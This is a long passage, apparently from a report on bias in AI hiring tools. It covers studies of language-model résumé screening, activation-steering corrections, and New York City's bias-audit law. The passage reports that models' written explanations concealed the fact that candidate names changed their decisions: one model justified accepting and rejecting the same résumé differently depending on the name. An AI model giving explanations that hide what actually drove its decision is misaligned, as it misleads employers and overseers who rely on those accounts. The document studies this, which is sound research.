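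All four instructions kept the gaps close to zero when the prompt was simple, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, all of which a real employer might well include. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

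The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted all the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page, which had been an obvious possible cause. Text from Palantir's site, for a job in Texas, produced a bias in the same direction. The researchers don't know what causes the bias.

Asking the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so the test used an earlier version instead.) An employer can't assume that a prompt that passed a fairness test will stay fair after someone adds a paragraph about the company or tightens the standard.

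The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, with its longer reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's identity changed the decision, and none of the reasoning acknowledged it. One résumé described about twenty years of mostly military IT work. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that experience, leadership and an engineering degree outweighed the poor presentation. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, counting the presentation and the military background against him.

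Either explanation would satisfy a recruiter who saw only one of them. Swapping the names immediately exposed discrimination that the explanations did not reveal, which illustrates why Kleinberg and colleagues put so much weight on experiments with the finished screener.

All these models date from 2024 or 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no effect of names on newer models, but they used simple requests, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias that way. The newer result therefore doesn't show whether newer models would stay fair with a careers page in the prompt.

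### How the internal edit works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, which is a characteristic pattern in how these numbers shift when the text suggests the concept. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs to change its output. Karvonen and Marks use it to keep an applicant's race and gender from affecting the rest of the computation.

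For race, the edit at each layer takes four steps:

1. Run the model on short descriptions of white people and of Black people, taken from the data of Tamkin and colleagues. Average the activations for each group, giving two lists, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by σ, the amount by which it usually varies. Otherwise a few numbers that swing widely could dominate. Then scale the result to a length of one, which gives the direction u.
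3. Find where each group's average lies along u by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. The midpoint between the two positions is b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. During screening, replace each list of activations v with v′.

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term in parentheses is how far the activations lie from the midpoint, and the formula moves them back by that distance. Karvonen and Marks do the same for gender and apply both corrections to every token at every layer.

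Suppose a model has two activations instead of thousands, with averages of (6, 6) for white people and (0, 2) for Black people, and typical variations of 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Dividing each number by its typical variation gives (3, 4), and scaling the result to a length of one gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The white average lies at 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.4 along this direction and the Black average at 1.6, so the midpoint is 5.

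Suppose the model reads the same résumé under two names. With a white-sounding name, the activations are (7, 6), which lie at 9 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The edit moves them to 5 by subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (4.6, 2.8). With a Black-sounding name, the activations are (4, 2), which lie at 4. The edit adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which also gives (4.6, 2.8). Later layers receive the same numbers for both names, so they can't treat the two applications differently.

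The example is simplified because the name changed the activations only along u. In a real model, the name will also change them in other directions, and the edit won't remove those differences. The edit also preserves whatever part of the activations distinguishes a strong résumé from a weak one, as long as that part doesn't lie along the direction for race or gender.

The edited model doesn't need to know an applicant's race. It applies the same formula to everyone, which makes the edit easier to defend under American law than separate cut-offs or re-ranked lists. The edit also shares the purpose of the ban on disparate treatment. Developers need group labels to find the direction, but the labels can come from invented people instead of applicants.

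A simpler edit sets everyone's value along the direction to zero instead of to the midpoint. It worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral Small but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. Zero can be a value that a model rarely or never produces, whereas the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open models because they couldn't access the activations of the commercial ones. In the realistic settings, it usually reduced the race and gender gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. This held for the prompt with Meta's details and for one that combined General Motors' details with the top-10% rule, where instructions alone had left racial gaps of up to 7.6 points. The directions came from invented paragraphs and the test used real résumés, so the edit worked on text other than the text used to build it.

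Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race, the applicant's college. They removed the signs of identity from the résumés and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges. Deleting names would not have reduced this bias, but the edit removed most of it, even though the edit was derived from descriptions of people's race and not from colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also suggests other things, such as prestige, but if the models had been responding only to prestige, an edit aimed at race would probably not have removed most of the bias.

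The table shows the side effects. The middle columns give the share of candidates each model recommended for an interview in the realistic setting, and the last column gives the change in each model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Recommended before | Recommended after | Change in test score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
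| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

The loss of general knowledge is small for three of the models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also tested steering and found no measurable loss when correcting a bias against dialect, but its sample of questions was too small to detect a change of a point or two.

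The changes in how many people each model recommended are harder to dismiss. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B's recommendation rate rose by 13.5 percentage points after the edit. The gaps by race and by gender were at most 12 points, so raising everyone to the rate of the best-treated group would lift the average by about 12 points at most. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient overall. With a simple prompt, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

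An employer could offset the edited models' leniency by raising its standard. A bigger problem is that nobody knew which of the 111 people were good at their jobs, so the experiment can't show whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates. A general knowledge test is a poor substitute for that evidence. The third premise requires the correction's drawbacks to be acceptable, but the one that matters most to employers, any decline in the quality of their hires, hasn't been measured for this method.

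### Other prompts, jobs and tasks

An edit is much more useful if a developer can make it once and rely on it everywhere. Nguyen and Tan had already found reasons to doubt that one edit would work everywhere. They looked for a 500-dimensional part of the activations instead of a single direction. They used a training procedure to find the part that, when copied from one applicant to another, most reliably made the model decide as though the names had been swapped. In Gemma 2B, copying this part had that effect about 85% of the time. They then replaced the part with its average over all four groups.

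On hiring decisions, the bias score fell from 8.55 to 5.31, much lower than any instruction had achieved without making the model reject everyone. Acceptance rates had ranged from 62% for Black applicants to 69.5% for white applicants, and now all lay between 66% and 67.5%. The bias score shows that changing the name still often changed the decision for a particular applicant, but these changes now went in both directions and mostly canceled out. Karvonen and Marks report differences in average rates, so some individual decisions in their results could also still depend on identity, even though the gaps were under a point.

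Nguyen and Tan next tested the edit they had learned from college admissions on other tasks and prompts. In hiring, it cut the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they rewrote the admissions prompt as a bulleted list, the edit lowered the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias, but no better than simply averaging all the activations at the edited layer. On Llama, the edit didn't fix hiring decisions even when it used a direction learned from hiring.

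Karvonen and Marks designed their test partly in response to these failures. Their edit generalized much better, but it's hard to say why because the two experiments differ in so many ways. Their models were roughly four to thirteen times larger than Nguyen and Tan's. They moved activations along one direction per trait, at every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions in one place.

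More recent evidence on transfer comes from outside hiring. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) used TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables and shares its basic design with language models. They tested it on two tasks, predicting urinary infections in young children and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They found a direction for race by changing the race in a record and seeing how the activations changed. They measured the effect of race as the average change in the predicted probability when they changed the race in a person's record.

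Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of eight settings, including all four in which the direction came from the other task. The exception was a direction learned from the defendant data and applied to the same data. It reduced the effect slightly at low strength but increased it by 16.5 percentage points at the strength used for the comparisons. The largest loss of accuracy was 5.5 points. Directions learned from more realistic changes, where a language model also adjusted features that might depend on race, reduced accuracy little or not at all but removed less of the effect. So a race direction can carry over between quite different tasks, at least in this model, but steering too strongly can increase the effect of race.

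Removing a direction can also backfire at ordinary strength. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing the gender direction from language models that make recommendations made their internal activity less sensitive to gender, as intended, but widened the gap between their recommendations for men and women.

Averages across jobs can hide a similar failure, because a bias toward men in some occupations can cancel out a bias toward women in others. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) report that existing steering methods often reduce the overall gap while widening the gaps within occupations. Karvonen and Marks's tests with real résumés covered only IT jobs, so they could not have detected this.

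Monteiro Paes and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, let the model learn its own edit by trial and error. For each occupation, a decision earns a reward if it goes against whichever stereotype the model currently follows, so overshooting into the opposite stereotype earns nothing. The procedure also penalizes large or widespread changes and limits how far the answers can drift from the original model's. The researchers report a better balance between reducing bias and preserving ability than earlier methods, and the user can adjust the strength of the edit. But their hiring task used pictures of people, so an employer would have to test the method again before using it to sort résumés.

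### Fair decisions and biased internals

Many recent models already treat matched applicants alike, at least when the prompt is simple. Without any correction, the racial gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* never exceeded about 3 points. However, two studies found differences between groups inside models whose decisions looked fair, so such models may still need editing.

In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on mortgage decisions. They gave it 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with names suggesting a Black applicant and 27.3% of those with names suggesting a white applicant. Inside the model, however, the difference between the two versions of an application grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost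 disappeared.

The researchers then used steering to create a bias instead of removing one. They took approved applications with white-sounding names and pushed the activations in the middle layers toward the average for Black-sounding names. At full strength, almost all the approvals turned into denials. Pushing approved applications with Black-sounding names toward the white-sounding average had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, approvals were easier to overturn for applications with Black-sounding names. In Llama 3.1, steering produced no reliable results.

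The push was up to 40 times the average difference between the groups, so the model would not behave this way in ordinary use. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, which suggests that race matters and not just any change of name. But those differences were also smaller, so the push was weaker. The practical concern is that something else could bring out the hidden difference. Tripathy and Buckmann did this by rewording the instructions or training the model slightly further. They were trying to produce discrimination, whereas Karvonen and Marks produced it using only a company's careers page.

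Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction representing expertise by comparing models' activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences typical of beginners. Steering three small models along this direction changed how often they recommended hiring someone. For example, steering Gemma-2 9B toward the beginner end cut its hiring rate from 78% to 53%. The researchers then gave the models the same 111 IT résumés with different names. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups, but the applicants' positions along the expertise direction did.

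This result is hard to interpret because the applicants that one of the three models rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the direction may not measure expertise. Still, if an applicant's name changes a model's estimate of competence, then identity affects more than a single direction for race. Fuentes and Mueller offer no correction, and they did not test whether Karvonen and Marks's edit would even out the scores.

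Hidden associations can matter even when a model's decisions are fair. Employers rewrite their prompts and vendors retrain their models, and either change may bring back a bias that the model had only suppressed. Anyone who relies on the decisions alone therefore has to repeat the test after each change. If a tool never changed, it would be reasonable to judge it only by its decisions, since recruiters have associations too and the law judges employers by what they do.

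### Traits and disparities the edit does not reach

Only someone who can read and change a model's activations can make such an edit. An employer that uses a closed model over the internet can change only the prompt, but it could run an open model instead and make the edit itself. The developer of a closed model could also build the edit in, though customers would then have to trust the developer or test the results themselves.

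The method also needs two groups to compare. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women. With more than two racial groups, there is no single midpoint between group averages, so a developer would have to work with several dimensions at once, as Nguyen and Tan did. Age is a continuous scale, so it has no natural pair of groups. Neither study tested age or disability, although Bone and colleagues found that every finished model they examined favored younger applicants.

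*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias in a language model could significantly increase or decrease other kinds. One possible reason is that the directions for different traits overlap. The formula brings race and gender exactly to their midpoints only if their directions are at right angles. If they overlap by 0.2, moving an applicant 5 units along the gender direction also moves her 1 unit along the race direction, and the formula does not correct for that.

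Even a perfect edit would only make a model treat two applicants alike if they differed in nothing but race, and real applicants differ in other ways too. As the earlier example of the perfect selector showed, a tool that passes every qualified applicant and nobody else can fall far below the four-fifths threshold, even when race is hidden from the model.

The model may also have learned poor criteria for judging applicants. If it marks people down for career gaps, it will reject more women than men, because more women take time off to raise children. Swapping names won't reveal this, so the employer would also have to compare selection rates between groups of real applicants.

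## What New York City's bias audits show

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring tools to have an outsider compare the tools' results between groups every year, and to publish the figures. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law, Local Law 144 of 2021, one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias. The law is a practical test of the first half of the fourth premise, that outsiders can check whether a tool is biased. So far the published audits show little about any particular employer's tool, partly because few employers have published one and partly because of what the rules let auditors do.

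### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, cover software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify, rank or recommend people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. A computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights, so a filter written by hand, such as one that rejects anyone without a nursing license, doesn't count. The rules also seem to exclude software that searches the web for candidates, as Amazon's tool did, because those people haven't applied.

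The law also applies only if the employer relies heavily on the output, meaning that it considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors doesn't need an audit.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose group is unknown.

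The employer must also notify applicants at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and explain how to ask for a different selection process or a disability accommodation, if one is available. The rules do not require employers to offer an alternative, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the provision as a right to "opt out".

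Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and DLA Piper puts the maximum at $1,500 per violation per day. At that maximum, a single violation that lasted a year could in theory cost more than half a million dollars.

None of these penalties depends on the audit's results, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the audit law, while the Commission on Human Rights enforces the city's ban on discrimination.

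The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the omission partly to industry lobbying. The omission matters for language models because an audit that followed New York's rules would not reveal the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found.

### Scores above the median

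For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios in the usual way. Many tools only produce a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these the auditor finds the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed, and calculates

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median / everyone in the group

The impact ratio is then each group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's.

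Few employers interview exactly half of their applicants, and the gap between groups can be very different at the cut-off they actually use. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, with these scores:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of all applicants | 18 | 2 |
| Rest of the top half | 32 | 48 |
| Bottom half | 50 | 50 |

Half of each group scores above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1, indicating no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, it interviews 18% of group A and 2% of group B, a ratio of 0.11.

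The measure can also make a tool look worse than it is in use. If 60 people from A and 40 from B score above the median, the published ratio is 0.67. An employer that uses the tool only to drop the lowest-scoring tenth might pass 92 people from A and 88 from B, a ratio of 0.96.

An earlier draft of the rules compared groups' average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because both overlook differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which carries out audits under the law. An auditor could fix the problem by reporting the ratio at several cut-offs, including the employer's own, but the rules don't require it.

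### How few audits anyone can find

The city doesn't appear to keep a public register of audits, so researchers have had to search employers' websites one by one. Wright, Muenster and colleagues did this with student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024). Gerchick and colleagues report that the search found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of 19 audits in the law's first six months.

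These numbers are tiny for a city where many employers use hiring software. But Wright and colleagues point out that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. A bank that ranks applicants with a model and posts no audit may be breaking the law, or it may be exempt because its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than the interview. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see how the recruiters make decisions. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

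Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job, in 44 reports. The reports came from 31 organizations, some of them vendors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report.

Some employers or auditors overwrote old audit results by posting the new year's at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they had finished checking it. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by one for 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use.

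### Ratios below four fifths

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues' smaller collection looks much more favorable, since 96% of its impact ratios were above 0.8. (A fifth of the 386 entries had missing information, so the 96% presumably refers to the rest.)

The two figures can both be true because a complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one below that level. Real ratios aren't independent, but the calculation shows that an audit can easily contain a low ratio even when low ratios are rare.

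Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance, because the rates of small groups are noisy. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but in an audit of 1,000 people must still report it for a group of 20. The rules don't require a significance test to separate chance differences from real ones.

All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. None came from comparing men with women overall. Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of results separately and found a low ratio in 23% of them. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four fifths of a white group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

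Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Most of these audits came from a single auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes made another group the standard of comparison. Suppose three groups pass at 60%, 50% and 42%. The third group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the first group, but 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, when compared with the second.

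The testing company HackerRank uses two of the tools to detect cheating. A high selection rate on these tools is bad for a group because it means the software flagged a larger share of its members. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their calculations.

### Pooled data and invented data

Auditors normally use historical data, which are records of a tool's use on real people. A single audit may pool records from several employers and many kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for how much data an employer must contribute.

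Suppose nine employers each run the same tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women and pass half of each. A tenth runs it on 100 men and 100 women and passes 50 men but only 10 women, an impact ratio of 0.2. Pooling all ten gives pass rates of 50% for men and 49.6% for women. The tenth employer can then post an impact ratio of 0.99 on its website.

Pooling employers' data can also create a gap that no single employer has. For example, a strict employer might pass 10% of both its 900 female and its 100 male applicants, while a lenient one passes 50% of both its 100 female and its 900 male applicants. Together they pass 14% of the women and 46% of the men, a ratio of 0.30, even though each employer passes women and men at the same rate.

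A pooled audit of pymetrics's models would have published the acceptable overall ratio that Bommasani and colleagues found for Black applicants, and hidden the adverse impact in some positions. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. They also found identical results in reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which suggests that several employers were publishing parts of the same analysis. The rules allow this, but an applicant can't tell from any of the four reports what results the tool produced at that company.

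When an employer has too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used historical data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. The rules require an explanation of how the auditor obtained the test data but set no standard for its quality. At least one audit used applicant scores generated by Python's random-number function, so it couldn't show whether the hiring tool was biased. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

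Some companies made strong claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed", even when it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

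### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Applicants don't have to disclose either trait, and the audits report how many didn't but otherwise exclude them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference these people could make. For a given group, let *a* be the number of known applicants, *s* the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If everyone unknown belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

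s / (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

If a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 100 applicants' group is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. It would be 25% (50/200) if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and 75% (150/200) if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them. If the highest group's rate is 50%, the published impact ratio is 1, but the true one could be as low as 0.5.

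When Gerchick and colleagues applied this to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, including any that were below 0.8 to begin with.

They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The worst cases for different groups also can't all be true at once, because each assigns the same unknown applicants to a different group. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it gets 20 of the 100 unknown ones, and its true rate lies between 50/120 and 70/120, or 42% to 58%. Against a highest rate of 50%, its impact ratio is at least about 0.83. Across all the audits, this assumption lowers the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 to 28%.

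Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools actually fall short. Gerchick and colleagues doubt the milder assumption, because the research they reviewed suggests that people who withhold their race or sex differ from those who give it. A tool's true ratio could be better or worse than its published one.

Employers could narrow the range without asking anyone for more information, because they know which of the unknown applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 50 of the 100. The group's selection rate would be lowest if the 50 rejected people all belonged to the group and the 50 selected people didn't, which gives 50/150, or 33%. It would be highest in the reverse case, at 100/150, or 67%. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the selection rate of the unknown applicants, but the law doesn't require it.

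### Enforcement and the Comptroller's review

Mullainathan's optimism about biased algorithms depended on a well-funded agency with trained auditors. But in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her agency, DCWP, was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this. DCWP had taken an "education-first" approach and received few complaints.

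In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that carries out such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

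DCWP relied mostly on complaints and had reportedly received only two (Hoodline, 2026). One reason may be that complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

A better phone line for complaints would be of limited help. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three things people can report: a missing audit, a missing summary and a missing notice. Applicants who never received a notice have the most to complain about, but they are the least likely to complain because they usually don't know that a tool assessed them.

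DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and use more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined the changes most likely to uncover employers that have posted nothing: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without them, and fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

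The agency's enforcement has become much more aggressive since January 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, though apparently not yet on hiring tools. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists cases against delivery companies over pay and against employment agencies over illegal fees, but none under Local Law 144. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), which describes the law as of August, mentions no penalty or rule change either. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

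The New York City Council has taken up the subject again. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and a bill from May would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal.

For now, employers have a weak incentive to comply. An audit costs money, and publishing a low ratio could lead to a lawsuit. Employers that publish nothing have faced little risk, because outsiders can't easily establish that the law applies to them.

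### A first step, and the objections to it

The law's defenders can fairly reply that before 2023 there were almost no published figures to criticize. Most of the vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed in 2019 did not discuss adverse impact in their own assessments. Since then, New York's law has led to the publication of more than a hundred sets of figures, including some for combinations of race and sex. The law also requires audits to state how many applicants' race or sex is unknown, which allowed Gerchick and colleagues to show how uncertain the ratios are. Most of the weaknesses they found have simple fixes, such as a public register, a standard format, and separate figures for each employer.

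Other places have not copied the audit requirement so far. Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's, according to Cunningham and Witt, but from October 2027 it will require notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a different reason to test. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation since January 2026. New York's audit law does not make such an effect a violation.

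Auditors mostly object that the law requires too little of their clients. Some told researchers that they had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's ambiguity would help companies choose flattering figures. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the rules don't specify what access an auditor should have, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether to audit the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell software for complying with the law, list the reliability of the data and the choice of groups among the law's problems.

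Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the New York law that also examine how a company manages its tool and assesses the risks, on the grounds that calculations alone won't prevent discrimination. This is sensible, but it gives employers who want an easy audit a reason to choose a different auditor.

In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter on the draft rules asked whether the law would apply to a candidate's score based 90% on interview ratings and 10% on a machine-learning tool's output. It might not, because the tool counts for less than the interview. But if the employer relies only on the combined score, one could argue that the law does apply. The final rules kept the wording about weight that had prompted the question.

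The same commenter objected that an audit consisting only of impact ratios equates bias with any difference between groups. The objection is strong because New York's summary doesn't have to include evidence that a test measures something the job requires. A good test of a skill that is unevenly distributed across groups can therefore have worse impact ratios than choosing candidates at random. The lack of a pass mark makes this less serious, since nobody has to drop a tool because of its ratio, but it also means that nobody has to fix one.

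### Whether an audit can confirm a correction

A tool's published impact ratio for women can rise from 0.69 to 0.92 in a year even if the tool hasn't changed. If the ratio rises that much after a vendor reweights its training data or edits its model's activations, the correction may have worked, but the rise alone doesn't prove it.

A hypothetical tool passes 60% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without one, regardless of sex. In the first year, 80% of the men and 40% of the women who apply have degrees. The tool passes 52% of the men and 36% of the women, a ratio of 0.69. The employer then recruits at universities, and the share of female applicants with degrees rises to 70%. The same tool now passes 48% of the women, and the ratio is 0.92.

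New York's audits often omit basic information about the tool and the job it was used for. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble comparing the 2023 and 2024 audits because they couldn't tell from the reports whether the tool had changed. Some of the later audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and others added new data to old. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job.

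The impact ratio may also be the wrong measure for the correction. Karvonen and Marks's edit could work perfectly and still leave the ratio unchanged if the groups' résumés differ in more than names. A vendor that equalizes selection rates could raise the ratio to 1 with a tool that still reacts to names, as long as the effects cancel out. An auditor would have to submit matched applications to tell these cases apart, and the law doesn't require that. The audits also don't measure how well the selected people did their jobs, so they can't show whether a correction made the tool worse at finding good workers.

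An audit of outcomes is much better at showing that a correction has failed. If a vendor claims to have equalized selection rates but a large gap persists among one employer's applicants for one job, the claim is false for that job. Bommasani and colleagues could show this for pymetrics because they had the records for each position, but New York's law lets employers publish a pooled figure instead.

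The most direct check on a correction would be to run the old and new versions of a tool on the same applications. Because the applicants, jobs and cut-off would be the same, any change in the ratio would come from the tool. An employer or vendor that kept the old version could do this in an afternoon, and an auditor could confirm the result.

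## Corrected tools in the hands of employers

Running the old and new versions of a tool on the same applications can confirm that a correction worked on the day of the test, but the fourth premise also requires the correction to last. After the test, employers set cut-offs, advertise different jobs and install updates, and recruiters decide what to do with the scores. Any of these can create a gap between groups even if nobody changes the correction.

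### Cut-offs, applicants, jobs and updates

Suppose a vendor tests its corrected tool on 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 people score at least 60 points, and 20 of them score at least 80. In group B, the numbers are 54 and 10. An employer with a cut-off of 60 gets an impact ratio of 54/60, or 0.90. Another employer has too many applicants, so it raises its cut-off to 80 and gets a ratio of 10/20, or 0.50, from the same scores.

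A small difference between two groups' average scores often matters more when the cut-off is high. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart, the impact ratio is 0.93 when 90% of the higher-scoring group passes, but 0.57 when only 10% of that group does. Instructions to a language model can act as a cut-off. Karvonen and Marks saw a racial gap return when they told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

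A correction also depends on who was in the data when the developer made it. HireVue and pymetrics looked for features that were closely correlated with a protected trait and removed them or gave them less weight. A feature that passes this check can fail it later. If men and women are equally likely to hold a certain programming certificate, a tool can reward it without favoring either sex. If the army then starts paying for its mostly male veterans to earn the certificate, it becomes a proxy for sex.

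Moving a tool to a different job can leave its results unjustified, even if the impact ratio stays the same. An employer filling night shifts at a warehouse might reasonably give credit for earlier night work, although a larger share of the men who apply have done it. If a manager copies those settings to a daytime office job, the same gap between men and women no longer has a job-related justification.

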